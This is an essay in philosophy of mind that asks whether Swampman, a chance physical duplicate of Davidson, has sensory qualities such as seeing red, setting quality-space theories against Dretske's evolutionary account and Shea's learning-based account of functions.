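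If that is right, two creatures can share an evolved function without sharing a quality, which counts against a theory on which function alone determines the quality. But both men evolved, so the case doesn't show that a creature with no evolved functions, such as Swampman, could have mental qualities. Someone who holds that theory could also deny that the two experiences differ. Berger argues that they do, on the grounds that our ordinary judgements about how things look to a person depend on what that person can tell apart. This seems true, but we learned to judge this way by dealing with people who all had pasts.

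### Seeing red for the first time

Rosenthal also says that for red to appear subjectively to a person is for it to seem to them "as it does when one consciously sees something red". One could take this as a comparison with earlier occasions, in which case nothing could appear red to Swampman on its first morning, because there were none.

Rosenthal's words don't require that reading. When an electrician tests a newly installed fire alarm, it sounds as it does when there is a fire, even if the building has never had one. "As it does when there is a fire" here means as it would if there were a fire. Rosenthal's phrase can likewise mean that the appearance of red is how things would seem to a person if she consciously saw something red.

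The historical reading also has a problem with ordinary people, because everybody sees red for a first time. If an appearance of red had to match an earlier one, the first could never occur, and so neither could any later one. Comparing it with how red things have appeared to other people doesn't help, because they also had a first time. In any case, Rosenthal's phrase concerns how a quality appears in consciousness. The quality itself depends on discrimination, so even someone who thought that the appearance required a past could accept that Swampman had the quality.

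Early learning is harder to dismiss, because Rosenthal calls it crucial for matching sizes, places and durations across the senses. But his account supports treating it as a cause of adult abilities, not as part of what the qualities are. He says an experimenter must establish just noticeable differences in size separately for sight and for touch. So each sense has its own qualities of size, and learning coordinates them.

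He mentions rare cases in which something looks a different size from the size it feels. Someone in that situation still has a visual quality of size and a tactile one, but the two disagree. So a lack of calibration doesn't leave someone without spatial qualities. Calibration also has little to do with colour, because only sight detects colours. An infant's experience might sharpen her ability to tell colours apart, and on Rosenthal's theory she would then have more colour qualities, but so would a duplicate with the same ability.

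### Nine colour samples and an injury

Suppose a woman can tell apart nine colour samples that run in a row from red to orange, each a JND from the next. She has nine qualities for them. An injury to her visual cortex then leaves her unable to tell the fourth, fifth and sixth samples from one another, although she can still tell all three from the third and the seventh. This is where the samples fall on her map before and after the injury:

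| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place before | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Place after | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The claim that she now has seven qualities assumes that present ability determines how many she has. On the evolutionary account, her visual system might still have the function of distinguishing the fourth sample from the fifth.

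Even if we accept the count, Rosenthal's account implies that the injury did not change her qualities for the samples she still discriminates as well as ever. He identifies a quality locally, as the property that lets a person tell a stimulus from its barely discriminable neighbours. The woman can still tell the first sample from the second, and the second from the third. Her qualities for the first two samples are therefore the same as before, and so are those for the last two. But she has lost her old quality for the fifth sample, because no state of hers now lets her tell that sample from the fourth and the sixth.

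She has a single, less precise quality instead of three precise ones. Rosenthal's theory allows for such qualities. He says a colour seen slightly off-centre produces a less precise quality than the same colour seen directly, and he represents the less precise quality by a larger region of the map.

The third sample is a borderline case. She can still only just tell it from the second and fourth samples, but the quality next to it, which used to be precise, now covers three samples. Her quality for the third sample has therefore changed if its neighbours are qualities, but not if they are samples. Rosenthal's definition mentions stimuli, which favours saying that it hasn't changed. The same goes for the seventh sample.

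On a holistic view, a quality depends on its relations to every other quality in its space. The first sample used to be eight JNDs from the ninth and is now only six from it, so her quality for the first sample is, strictly, a new one. Every other sample has also moved closer to some of the rest, so seven new qualities have replaced all nine of her old ones. This is hard to believe, since she sorts the red samples exactly as she always did.

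Rosenthal calls such holism unfounded. He thinks it results from treating similarity as basic and from a common shortcut for building quality spaces. Instead of testing every JND, an experimenter asks which of two samples is more like a third, repeats this for many sets of three, and uses a computer to find the arrangement that best fits the answers. Each sample's position then depends on its relations to all the others. Rosenthal accepts this as a practical method but denies that it shows what makes a quality the one it is.

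Berger's theory is closer to holism. He calls it quasi-holistic because the content of a colour experience depends on its relations to other colour experiences, but not to experiences of sounds or smells. He discusses a version of the same problem between people. Since people differ in what they can discriminate, any two people's experiences are unlikely to have exactly the same quality. Berger replies that their qualities can be similar enough for practical purposes, and he suggests comparing two quality spaces with a homeomorphism, a continuous one-to-one mapping that may stretch or squeeze a space but may not tear it or glue parts of it together.

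A homeomorphism alone doesn't determine which of the injured woman's qualities match her old ones. Suppose we treat her range of colours as a continuous line that spans eight JNDs before the injury and six afterwards. Several homeomorphisms map the old line onto the new one. If we shrink the line evenly, the old place of the third sample, two JNDs from the red end, moves to one and a half, halfway between the new places of the second and third samples. If we squeeze only the middle, the third sample keeps its place. We could even reverse the line, so that her old reds matched her new oranges.

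Berger says we need a "suitable version" of the procedure, and one could require that version to match places that the same samples occupy. This gives a sensible answer for the injured woman. But then which qualities are the same depends partly on the samples, not only on the relations among the qualities.

Someone who leaves stimuli out, as Clark wants to, can't avoid holism by identifying each quality only by its neighbours. In the original row, every quality from the second to the eighth has one neighbour on each side. Without the samples, only their relations to more distant qualities distinguish them. The structure-only account must therefore accept that a change in one part of the space affects the rest.

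In their joint paper, Berger and Rosenthal say instead that the mental quality of a shade of red lets a person tell that shade from "all other color stimuli", not only from its neighbours. Although this sounds holistic, it implies only a moderate change in the woman's case. She can still tell the first, second, third, seventh, eighth and ninth samples from everything else, so those six qualities survive, and a single new one replaces the three in the middle.

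Whichever view we prefer, we are comparing what she could do before the injury with what she can do after it, but her earlier abilities don't help determine her later qualities. A duplicate of her that formed by chance after the injury would have the same seven qualities, even though it never had nine.

### Mental qualities as representations

Berger and Rosenthal say that each mental quality represents the stimulus property it lets a person discriminate. If history determines what a state represents, this might seem to imply that Swampman, who has no history, lacks mental qualities. They also say that the mental quality red is accurate if and only if it results from a corresponding instance of red in the world.

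This doesn't change the verdict on Swampman, because neither condition refers to the past. A quality's place among the person's discriminations determines whether it corresponds to red, and its present cause determines whether it is accurate. The theory also allows for mistakes. If Davidson would have seen a grey picture of a banana as faintly yellow, Swampman will too, because it has the same brain, even though it has never seen a banana. Berger and Rosenthal count this yellow quality as inaccurate because nothing yellow produced it, whereas the historical theories don't count it as a mistake. Berger and Rosenthal's explanation assumes that there are normal conditions for Swampman, in which its yellow quality responds to yellow things.

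Berger also allows a second standard of accuracy, which depends on a group. He imagines Tanya, who has ordinary colour vision, and Dana, who is red-green colour-blind. Tanya sees one sample as red and another as yellow, but Dana can't tell them apart. Dana makes no mistake when judged by her own colour space, but she misperceives the red sample as yellow when judged by a standard space based on humans with normal sight. Berger says that if Dana belonged to an alien species, we might judge her by that species' colours instead.

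Swampman has no parents, so it isn't human if species membership depends on descent. One could then argue that the human standard doesn't apply to it and that its history therefore matters. But in *Quality-Space Functionalism about Color*, Berger mentions other reasons for grouping creatures together, including similar visual pathways, similar surroundings and overlapping colour spaces. Swampman belongs with us by all of these measures. Even if we excluded it, we would lose only one way of assessing its perceptions. It would still have its own colour space, with a quality for each position in it.

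Berger and Rosenthal leave room for history in their account of how people recognise things. They think a person can see the colour and shape of a tomato through mental qualities alone, but needs a concept to see it as a tomato. They take no side on what gives concepts their content, so someone who agrees with Davidson about thought could combine his view with theirs. On this combined view, Swampman would have the mental qualities of seeing something red and round when it first looked at a tomato, but it could not yet see the thing as a tomato.

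## Evolutionary function as the source of sensory qualities

Rosenthal and Berger ask only what a creature can discriminate now, so their theory seems to give Swampman the same mental qualities as Davidson. Fred Dretske came to the opposite conclusion in his 1995 book *Naturalizing the Mind*. Like them, he thought that a visual state with the quality red represents something as red. But he also thought that a state can represent only what it has the function of detecting, and that functions come from the past. His argument runs as follows:

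1. The quality of an experience is a property that the experience represents something as having.
2. A state represents a property if and only if it has the function of indicating that property.
3. A sensory system has functions of this kind because natural selection favoured its predecessors for indicating those properties.
4. Swampman's sensory systems have no predecessors, so natural selection never favoured any.
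5. So no state of those systems has the function of indicating anything, and none of them represents anything.
6. So Swampman's sensory states have no qualities.

Dretske accepted this conclusion. Lalor (1999), in *Intentionality and Qualia*, reports that Dretske also held the stronger view that a being without an evolutionary history has no mental content of any kind. On that view, Swampman would have no thoughts about the tomato either.

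### Qualities as properties that experiences represent

Dretske uses the word "quality" for the red of the tomato itself. The visual state has the property of representing that red, but isn't itself red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards it as harmless to use "quality" for either property, so we can take Dretske to mean that a state has the mental quality red if it represents something as red in the way the senses do.

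Dretske's reason, given in *Experience as Representation*, is that we tell experiences apart by what they represent. We shelve a biography of Oscar Wilde apart from a history of the Spanish Civil War because the books describe different things, not because their paper differs. Similarly, we distinguish an experience of an orange pumpkin from one of a pink rat by the colours and shapes that things seem to have. Nothing in the brain has to be orange or pink for either experience to occur. Someone who looks into a person's brain sees the tissue that does the representing but not what it represents, just as someone who can't read Chinese sees the characters in a book but not the story. Dretske knows of no other materialist theory that explains this.

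Dretske's argument about Swampman doesn't need all of this view. On what the encyclopedia calls weak representationalism, a mental quality involves more than representing but never occurs without it. The encyclopedia describes this weaker view as fairly uncontroversial, except perhaps for pains and itches. Even on this view, Swampman has no mental qualities if its states represent nothing. Berger and Rosenthal also hold that each mental quality represents a property of a stimulus, so they can resist Dretske only by denying that representing requires a function with a history. On their account, a quality's place among the person's discriminations determines what it represents.

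### From indicating to representing

A state indicates a property if it varies reliably with that property. The position of a speedometer's needle indicates the speed of the car, but it also indicates how fast the axle is turning. It represents speed because people built it and use it to measure speed. Dretske calls such representations conventional. Nobody assigned functions to events in the brain, so he attributes their functions to natural selection. If ancestors who responded differently to ripe and unripe fruit left more descendants, that difference helps explain why the descendants have the visual systems they do.

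This gives Dretske part of an answer to the problem of the light meter, which detects light and also has a history, because the meter owes its function to engineers who already had minds. But plants evolved to respond to light without engineers, and few people think that a sunflower has mental qualities. Dretske therefore adds that an inherited representation counts as an experience only if the creature can learn to use it in thought, which a sunflower can't do. Skokowski's *Review of Naturalizing the Mind* illustrates this condition with an early stage of vision that registers abrupt changes in brightness. We inherited this mechanism, but we can't learn to form beliefs about its output, so on Dretske's view that output isn't part of our experience.

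Learning plays no other part in determining a quality. In Skokowski's example, a child who sees a tree for the first time has the same visual experience as an adult who sees it from the same angle, though only the adult believes that it is a tree. So on Dretske's theory, but not on the learning account, an ordinary infant can see red the first time it looks at something red.

### Error and hallucination

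The main attraction of functions is that something can have a function and fail to perform it. If a speedometer's needle sticks at 100 miles per hour, it no longer indicates how fast the car is going. If representing were only indicating, the stuck needle would represent nothing about the car's speed and so couldn't misrepresent it. But the needle still has the function of indicating speed, so it misrepresents a parked car as moving at 100 miles per hour.

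Dretske explains hallucinations in the same way. He imagines a radar screen showing the kind of blip that an aircraft approaching from the east normally produces. The screen represents such an aircraft even if none is there. Likewise, when someone hallucinates a pink rat, her visual state represents pink, although nothing pink is in front of her or inside her head. Some philosophers had concluded from such cases that she must be aware of a nonphysical pink object, which they called a sense datum. Dretske thinks she is aware only of properties, which nothing around her has.

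On the evolutionary account, the hallucination keeps its quality because the brain state keeps its function. For the same reason, the woman's loss of her eyes does not change the quality of her dream of a tomato.

History also helps with the problem of standard conditions. A theory on which a state represents whatever it responds to in the best conditions has to say which conditions those are. Lalor mentions a case in which the same physical state represents cracks to the inhabitants of one planet and shadows to those of another. Correlations don't settle which of the two the state represents in a chance duplicate of these creatures, but evolved functions would settle it in a creature that had them. According to Pautz's *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism*, every standard theory of representation appeals to the past or the future at this point, and Michael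 Tye, who used to rely on optimal conditions, has adopted a historical theory like Dretske's.

This is an advantage over Berger and Rosenthal in explaining mistakes, since they have to assume that there are normal conditions for Swampman. But it doesn't show that a state that can't be mistaken has no quality, unless we already agree that the quality consists in representing something correctly or incorrectly.

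### The intuition that duplicates share experiences

Many philosophers reject Dretske's conclusion because they think that exact physical duplicates must have the same experiences. Horgan and Tienson hold that what an experience is like does not depend, "except perhaps causally", on anything outside the head. Lalor reports that Ned Block devised an accidental creature like Swampman specifically to counter evolutionary theories, after their defenders had appealed to natural selection in answer to his Inverted Earth case. Dretske felt the difficulty himself. Many philosophers accept that two biologically identical people can have different beliefs about a liquid, one believing it is water and the other that it is a different substance, but fewer accept that the liquid could look different to them.

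He replies by comparing experiences to gauges and hearts. A piece of metal that takes the form of a fuel gauge by chance isn't for measuring anything, though one might at first think that any exact duplicate of a fuel gauge is a fuel gauge. Likewise, on the historical view, a chance duplicate of a heart isn't a heart. If our first opinions about duplicates are wrong in these cases, they may be wrong about experiences too. Pautz suggests answering that we drop our opinion about hearts after a moment's thought but keep our conviction about experiences.

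For the comparison to support his view, Dretske would also have to show that having a mental quality is more like being a heart than like pumping. The chance duplicate of a heart lacks only the original's function, so pumping badly would not count as a failure for it. If a surgeon connected it to blood vessels, it would pump as well as the original. On Rosenthal's account, having a mental quality is more like pumping, because a quality is what lets its owner tell stimuli apart. The gauge and heart examples show that physical duplicates can differ in some respects, which the mosquito-bite example had already shown.

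Dretske also argued, in Skokowski's summary, that a person can see red without having the concept of red, but needs the concept to become aware that she is having an experience of red. Whether she has the concept depends partly on her past dealings with the world, so two physical duplicates could differ in what they are aware of about their own experiences. Someone who separates qualities from awareness, as Rosenthal does, can accept this and still say that both duplicates have the quality red.

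### Whether the intuition is an intuition

Pautz makes a more radical criticism. He suspects that duplicates do share their experiences, but he denies that this is obvious before we learn any science. Euclid believed that we see by rays that travel out from the eye. On that theory, two people with identical heads could have different experiences because their rays land on things of different shapes. According to naive realism, when someone sees a tomato, the red they are aware of belongs to its surface, so duplicates looking at different surfaces could also have different experiences. Even the theory of sense data allows this, since sense data are distinct from the person who is aware of them. If it were self-evident that duplicates share all their experiences, we could dismiss these theories on hearing them. Pautz thinks we plainly can't, and he cites research from 2002 suggesting that many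 people still believe that something leaves the eye when we see.

He adds that looking at things gives some support to the opposite view, because when we watch a balloon deflate, the change seems to be in the balloon and not in ourselves. He concedes that headaches may be different, since a headache seems to belong wholly to the person who has it. Dretske's theory covers headaches too, so the intuition remains somewhat persuasive in that case.

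Pautz suspects that many philosophers feel sure of the intuition because they learned early in life that every change in experience comes with a change in the brain, and then mistook a conclusion from science for something self-evident. But this correlation doesn't support the intuition. Every change in our thoughts about water also comes with a change in the brain, yet many philosophers believe that those thoughts depend partly on our surroundings. When someone looks from a yellow thing to a blue one, both her brain state and the colour it normally tracks change, so the evidence fits both theories equally well.

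A critic of Dretske could claim only that it is possible for Swampman to see red, just as Ludwig claims only that his duplicate could have thoughts. This would refute Dretske, because he is defining what it is to have the quality, and a definition can't have even one possible exception. Pautz agrees that we can conceive of such an exception. But we can just as easily conceive of a creature whose brain is in the same state as ours and who sees green, or nothing. A materialist who trusted both thoughts would have to give up both Dretske's theory and the theory that qualities are brain states. If any form of materialism is true, many of the cases we can imagine are impossible. Pautz compares relying on what we can imagine to relying on the forecasts of someone who is wrong about the wind half the time. So only people who reject materialism can use this argument.

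### A universe ten seconds old

Swampman's case is odder than the cases in Euclid's theory, where people's experiences differ because of what is in front of them at the time. Pautz supposes that you see red for ten seconds, then imagines a universe that is exactly like ours during those ten seconds but came into existence at their start. Your counterpart there has a brain like yours and is looking at the same kind of tomato in the same light, but has no evolutionary past, so on Dretske's theory it has no experience of red. In another imagined universe, our ancestors evolved so that your present brain state has the function of tracking green. On that theory, you would be seeing green there, although nothing else would differ during the ten seconds.

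Pautz calls the opposing principle phenomenal localism. It implies that what someone experiences during a period depends only on what the whole universe is like during that period. He finds this principle intuitive, and all the earlier theories he considers, including Euclid's rays, naive realism and sense data, are compatible with it. His criticism of the duplicate intuition therefore helps Dretske much less than it might seem to, because it shows that surroundings could matter to experience but doesn't make it easier to believe that the remote past could when the surroundings are the same.

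Pautz still thinks that a defender of Dretske can resist this intuition. People once had similar intuitions about causation and about what it takes to think about water, and Hume and Putnam persuaded many of them otherwise. Materialists also lack a good explanation of how we could know, without investigation, that a property has nothing to do with the past. Perhaps we have the intuition because we can tell that we are seeing red without looking into our history, and we wrongly infer that our history isn't involved. Pautz's three-year-old daughter can tell by looking that something is a heart, although on the historical view it is a heart only because of its evolutionary past.

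These replies give us reasons to be less confident in the intuition, but they don't support the claim that the past matters to qualities. Support for that claim has to come from the merits of Dretske's theory, such as its treatment of hallucination.

### The accidental brain in a vat

A further merit appears in a case more extreme than Swampman's. Pautz imagines a brain that forms by chance in a vat and spends its whole life there alone, without eyes or muscles. It is an exact duplicate of your brain as you look at a tomato. Its states never had the function of tracking anything, so on Dretske's theory it has no experience of the tomato.

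That may seem as unbelievable as the verdict on Swampman. But Pautz asks what follows if the brain does have your experience. Your experience matches the world only if something round is in front of you, so the brain in the vat must be in a state that concerns roundness rather than squareness. What physical fact connects that state to roundness? The brain has never responded to anything round. If someone attached it to eyes and a body in the usual way, the state would respond to round things, but with different connections the same state would respond to square things and guide movements suited to them. The wide present-capacity account had the same problem with colour when someone attached eyes with swapped pigments.

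Pautz concludes that anyone who accepts that the brain has this experience must treat its relation to roundness as basic, with no explanation in physical terms. They must also accept a great many laws that link particular patterns of brain activity to particular shapes and colours and have no explanation themselves. Pautz prefers a view of this kind but admits that these are drawbacks. Dretske avoids them because, for him, a pattern of activity represents roundness by having the function of tracking roundness.

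This argument is a good reason to take Dretske seriously, but it supports the historical view less than it first appears to. Unlike the brain in the vat, Swampman has a visual state that occurs when something round is in front of it and guides its hand around the object. A narrow present-capacity account can use those facts to connect the state with roundness, and can agree with Dretske that the brain in the vat has no such experience. Only the wide and structure-only accounts have to explain how an isolated brain could represent a shape. The argument is also weaker for colour, since some philosophers deny that physical objects have the colours we see.

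Pautz thinks that only empirical arguments can decide whether physical duplicates must share their experiences, and he asks philosophers to look at neuroscience and at measurements of perception. His comparison of blue with purple and green, described earlier, is one such argument. If the similarities between colour experiences match similarities in brain activity more closely than similarities between surfaces, a function of tracking surfaces may not be enough to determine which quality an experience has. But the participants in these experiments all have evolutionary pasts, so the results can't directly show what happens in a creature without one, and could only undermine the theory that gave us a reason to deny that Swampman has mental qualities.

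### History and present behaviour

If Davidson's visual state has the quality red and Swampman's has none, it's hard to see what effect the quality has, since both reach for the tomato at the same speed and for what seems to be the same reason. In the same way, a vending machine accepts a perfect counterfeit coin as readily as a real one, because the coin's origin has no effect inside the machine. Pautz mentions a similar objection by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that whatever causes behaviour must be local.

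Dretske can draw here on his earlier book *Explaining Behavior*, which, as Skokowski notes, distinguishes behaviour from bodily movement. When someone reaches out, the movement is the arm going out, and the behaviour is an inner state making the arm go out. A present event triggers the movement, but history can explain why the brain has the connections that let this state produce it. History can therefore help explain behaviour without acting on the arm.

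This works fairly well for beliefs. If a wasp stings a boy and he then avoids wasps, his own past has changed what the sight of a wasp makes him do. Natural selection affects which animals have descendants rather than changing an individual in this way, so it explains why Davidson was born with a certain kind of visual system. When he reaches for a tomato, that system would work the same way whatever its origin.

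Explaining mental qualities by evolved function raises a further problem that explaining beliefs this way doesn't. We began by identifying a quality by its perceptual role, as whatever about a state lets a person tell red things from orange ones. Swampman can tell them apart, so his state shares whatever makes this possible in Davidson's. That can't be an evolved function, because Swampman has no evolutionary history. If Dretske's followers identified qualities in some other way, such as by what experiences represent, they couldn't claim to be explaining the same property as Rosenthal, and we would need a reason to think that theirs is the one we ordinarily mean by the red of an experience.

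### Introspection and ancestry

Someone who looks at a tomato can tell at once that she is having an experience of red, but she can't tell by introspection that she has ancestors. If having the right ancestors is part of having the quality, it may seem that she can't know she has it.

Dretske's account of introspection makes this less puzzling. Skokowski compares it to a surgeon who learns about a patient's organs by watching an ultrasound screen. To learn about her experience, the woman attends to the tomato's colour and relies on a general belief that connects experiences of red with red things. She doesn't inspect the experience itself, so we shouldn't expect her to discover everything it consists in. Pautz makes a similar point with the example of his daughter and the heart. An adult who disbelieves in evolution can know that something is a heart, or that she sees red, without knowing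 what follows from this according to biology.

Dretske's theory does not let someone prove by introspection alone that she evolved. She could argue that she sees red, that only creatures with evolved senses see red, and that she therefore has ancestors. But she can't know the second premise by introspection, because it is Dretske's theory and needs evidence like any other.

Dretske denies that Swampman has any thoughts, so he can reject the objection that it would be deceived about its own experience when it says "I see red" as confidently as a person would. In *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?*, he argues that if we think at all, we don't have to worry about how we know what we think. He is puzzled by how we get from the thought that there is beer in the fridge to the fact that we think so. On his theory, a woman who wonders whether she is a swampman can't be one, though her brain would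 go through the same states if she were.

So the reply works for qualities as long as it also works for beliefs. Suppose we accept Lalor's view that Swampman starts having thoughts after a single completed look, but keep Dretske's requirement that qualities come from evolution. After some time among English speakers, Swampman might come to believe that it sees red, and it would be wrong for the rest of its life. This combination is much harder to accept than denying Swampman both thoughts and qualities or granting it both.

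### Swampman's descendants

Swampman's children raise a problem about when qualities begin. If natural selection can favour a whole swamp body at once, as Lalor thinks, an evolutionary theorist can hold that the second generation has content. If it can't, Swampman's descendants may never have content. Lalor expects defenders of Swampman to object even if only the first generation lacks it.

The choice is more awkward for colour vision. Suppose two swamp people live beside a river and eat grey fish. Their colour vision works perfectly but contributes nothing to their survival. They have a daughter. Her eyes exist partly because her parents could see the fish, but colour vision didn't help to produce her, so it's unclear why it should have a function in her case. It might have had one if her parents had instead lived on ripe fruit, such as berries, which they found by its colour. The qualities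 of the daughter's experiences would then depend on her parents' diet, even if she grew up physically the same in both cases.

A defender can reply that functions emerge gradually, so there may be no first creature with a given function. This is reasonable for hearts, since it doesn't much matter when a pumping organ became a heart. It also seems acceptable for beliefs, which often have indefinite content. It's harder to say what the intermediate stage would be for qualities. A state can have an imprecise quality, like that of a colour seen slightly off-centre, but the daughter may discriminate colours as finely as we do. Her state would have to be partway between having the quality red and having no quality, without being any less precise.

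### Whether swamp cases matter

Some defenders of historical theories don't think they have to make Swampman's case seem natural. According to Lalor, Ruth Millikan and David Papineau reply that their theories are empirical accounts of what beliefs are, not analyses of what we mean by words like "belief". On their view, if a theory conflicts with an intuition about an imaginary creature, we should doubt the intuition. A chemist who says that water is H2O needn't worry about a story in which some other liquid looks and tastes like water. Lalor adds that our ordinary ways of classifying things depend on how the world usually works. We can safely call something a duck if it looks, walks and quacks like one, because it's so unlikely that anything else would.

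For beliefs, an independent argument supports this reply. A belief can be true or false, so it must meet or fail to meet some standard. If standards come from history, as these philosophers think, something with no history can't have beliefs, however much it seems to. Mental qualities don't obviously need such a standard, since the red of a hallucination can be just the same as the red of a tomato in good light. Lalor himself separates the two questions, saying that he has not shown whether a swampman without content would have conscious experiences, though he suspects that it wouldn't.

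The analogy with chemistry is also imperfect. Chemists can separate a liquid's composition from its appearance and find out which explains its behaviour. In ordinary perceivers, evolved function and present ability nearly always occur together, and present ability explains how they sort colours. So although the reply shows that intuition alone can't refute Dretske, it doesn't show that scientists have discovered, or could discover, that qualities depend on history.

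Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, dismisses swamp cases. He says they imitate laboratory experiments by keeping everything constant except one factor. The Swampman case keeps a person's inner states and future behaviour but "reduces 'history' to zero". Dennett objects that the result is only an intuition, and that our imagination is hard to control. He asks whether a cow's offspring would be a shark if it matched one atom for atom, and thinks a biologist would take the question for a poor joke.

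Dennett's best comparison is with magnets, which attract iron and whose atoms have a certain alignment. If physicists found something that had the alignment but didn't attract iron, they would have to revise their science, and that would matter far more than whether to call it a magnet. He would presumably say the same about a creature that behaved like us without any history of evolution or learning.

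That may be right about the word "belief". If Swampman moved into Davidson's house, its neighbours could agree on everything it would do without settling whether to call its inner states beliefs. It seems less satisfactory for pain. If the duplicate of the man having a heart attack clutched its chest and screamed, a doctor deciding whether to give it morphine would want to know whether it was in pain, and she wouldn't regard that as a question about a word. Dennett's dismissal also gives Dretske no support, because ignoring swamp cases removes an objection to historical theories without giving us a reason to accept them. Dennett himself counts a difference between two people's brains as psychological only if it could affect their behaviour, and a difference in ancestry alone never would.

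Ordinary evolution, like the lightning strike, can produce a creature that discriminates without an evolved function for doing so. In the standard evolutionary story that Lalor describes, a random mutation first gives an animal a visual mechanism that responds to edges, and natural selection then favours it. Colour vision must have developed similarly. Some of our ancestors were the first in their line to distinguish red from green, and if this helped them to find fruit, their descendants inherited the ability for that reason.

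On the evolutionary account, the first of these animals had no separate qualities for red and green, but its distant descendants had them, even if they were no better at picking out fruit. The two qualities would have appeared only after the ability to tell the colours apart had helped generations of animals to find food. Dretske could say that the first animal's eyes already had the function of indicating colours in general, but that function can't explain why the animal would have one quality for red and another for green, because natural selection had not yet favoured any of its ancestors for telling these two colours apart.

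## Learning, and functions that need no past

Suppose the first animal in its line to tell red from green learns, in a single day, to eat red berries and leave green ones. On the evolutionary account, this learning makes no difference to the animal's mental qualities. But if learning can also give a state a function, the animal may have gained two new qualities that day.

### Inherited and acquired functions

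Dretske agreed that learning creates functions. Skokowski explains that Dretske called a function systemic if the individual inherited it and acquired if it came from the individual's own learning. He used this distinction to tell experiences, which represent things through systemic functions, from thoughts, which do so through acquired ones. He compared what evolution gives us to a speedometer with a blank dial, and learning to painting numbers on it. The needle already moves precisely with the car's speed, but a driver can't do much with it until the numbers are there.

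Dretske had good reasons to tie qualities to inherited functions. Most people can see hundreds of colours but have concepts for only a few dozen. If concepts determined qualities, all the shades that someone calls "olive" would look the same to her. He also describes a viewer who is briefly shown seven cards and then eight. She may believe both times that there were seven, although the two experiences differ.

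These examples show that qualities don't depend on learned concepts. But people can learn to tell things apart without learning to classify them. On Rosenthal's theory, a perfumer who learns to distinguish two synthetic musks now has two qualities instead of one. Dretske would have to trace the new quality to evolution, although none of her ancestors smelled either musk.

He could reply that evolution gave the nose a general function of indicating smells, which covers new ones too. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, compares two kinds of learning that are relevant to this reply. Infants prefer to look at faces, and the mechanism by which they learn faces plausibly has the evolved function of tracking individual people. So when an infant learns to recognise its aunt, the new state has the function of tracking the aunt, even if nobody rewarded the infant. Classical conditioning,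 in which an animal learns that one stimulus goes with another, has a much less specific function. It evolved to track something useful that goes with a pattern of input, which tells us very little about what any newly learned association is for. A general function of indicating smells seems closer to that of conditioning, and it is too vague to explain why the perfumer has these two qualities rather than one.

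### Shea's swamp monkeys

Shea lets a state's function come from evolution or from the individual's own life. His theory is about subpersonal states, such as those that steer a person's arm while she thinks about something else. What these states represent depends on the system's task functions, which are outcomes that meet two conditions:

- The system produces the outcome robustly, which means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. A squirrel that reaches a bird feeder in spite of wind, thin branches and a metal collar does this.
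- Something has stabilised the outcome. Natural selection may have favoured it, the individual may have learned it from feedback, or it may have helped to keep the individual alive. (For artefacts, deliberate design will do instead.)

In the simplest cases, an internal state represents a feature of the world if its correlation with that feature helps explain how the system achieves such an outcome.

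Shea imagines two monkeys that lightning has produced in a swamp. One reaches for grapes and grasps them. The other just as reliably reaches 15 degrees to the right of every grape. He thinks neither monkey is getting anything right or wrong at first. After a while, grasping grapes has fed the first monkey and rewarded its way of reaching, but nothing similar has happened to the second. If an injury now makes the first monkey reach to the right as well, we can say that it fails because it misrepresents where the grape is. If only its present dispositions counted, we would have to say that it was succeeding at a new task, reaching to the right of grapes.

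So Shea accepts that a newly formed swamp system represents nothing, but unlike Dretske he thinks it soon will. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) point out that his view also allows for representation in artificial systems, which learn but didn't evolve.

Shea doesn't extend this verdict to the whole of Swampman's mind. He thinks a swamp human might represent things from the start, because it is conscious or because its thinking is so much more sophisticated. So he need not deny that Swampman sees red on its first morning. But mental qualities, as Rosenthal understands them, also occur in states that nobody is aware of, such as those in the priming experiments. Someone could apply Shea's account to these states and then extend it to mental qualities in general.

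The extension has a weakness, because Shea's argument relies on the need to separate success from failure. Imagine two swamp people beside the berry bush, one disposed to eat the red berries and the other the green. If the green ones are poisonous, the second person will soon be ill. A history of feeding may make the first person's behaviour a success. But both tell the berries apart equally well, and we can see this without knowing which berries are good for them. If a quality is whatever enables someone to tell colours apart, Shea's reason for requiring a history doesn't obviously apply to it.

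### How much practice Swampman would need

Lalor thought one completed look could be enough for Swampman's states to be about something. On Shea's account, the look has to lead to something that affects later behaviour, so even an hour of watching a sunset would not make Swampman's states represent red unless the watching had such an effect.

A single episode may be enough for a behavior to acquire a function, since Shea allows that animals sometimes learn from one trial. But he excludes lucky accidents. If Swampman leaned over to pick up a tomato and a falling branch missed its head as a result, picking up tomatoes would not acquire the function of avoiding branches.

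Learning could give Swampman's behaviour a function even though Swampman can sort fruit perfectly well from the start. Shea says that feedback can explain why a habit persists as well as why it arose, so a reward could provide that function by keeping up a habit that Swampman already had by luck.

A larger difficulty is that the reward may favour the wrong property. Shea describes a rainforest frog that lays its eggs in small pools, nearly all of which are inside pitcher plants. The frog finds the pools by the sight and smell of the plants. Shea concludes that it represents the water rather than the plants, because its success depends only on finding water. By the same reasoning, if Swampman used its visual state only to choose tomatoes to eat, the state would represent ripeness rather than redness, however many tomatoes it ate.

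An afternoon of varied tasks would do more for Swampman's colour qualities than a month of sorting tomatoes. Shea thinks that using a representation in many ways tends to make its content more specific. Ripeness explains why Swampman succeeds with tomatoes, but not why it stops at a traffic light or finds the other sock of a red pair, whereas redness is common to all three tasks.

### Whether qualities could arrive by degrees

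Shea says a swamp system would acquire its functions piecemeal. Swampman might therefore acquire some colour qualities before others. Berger points out that on theories like Dretske's, a creature could experience one colour and no others, because each state represents its colour independently of the rest. If we replaced evolution with learning in such a theory, Swampman could have the quality red on Monday and acquire green on Tuesday. Quality-space theory rules this out, because a colour's place on the map depends on other colours. But Swampman's qualities could still become more precise under that theory. He could start with one quality for all the reddish shades and later acquire separate ones for scarlet and crimson.

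It is harder to see how a single quality could be partly present. Shea says stabilisation comes in degrees, since a habit may have a long history of reward or hardly any. But he thinks even a marginal function can give a state genuine content, though that content explains less about behaviour. So a weak function would not make Swampman's red fainter or less precise.

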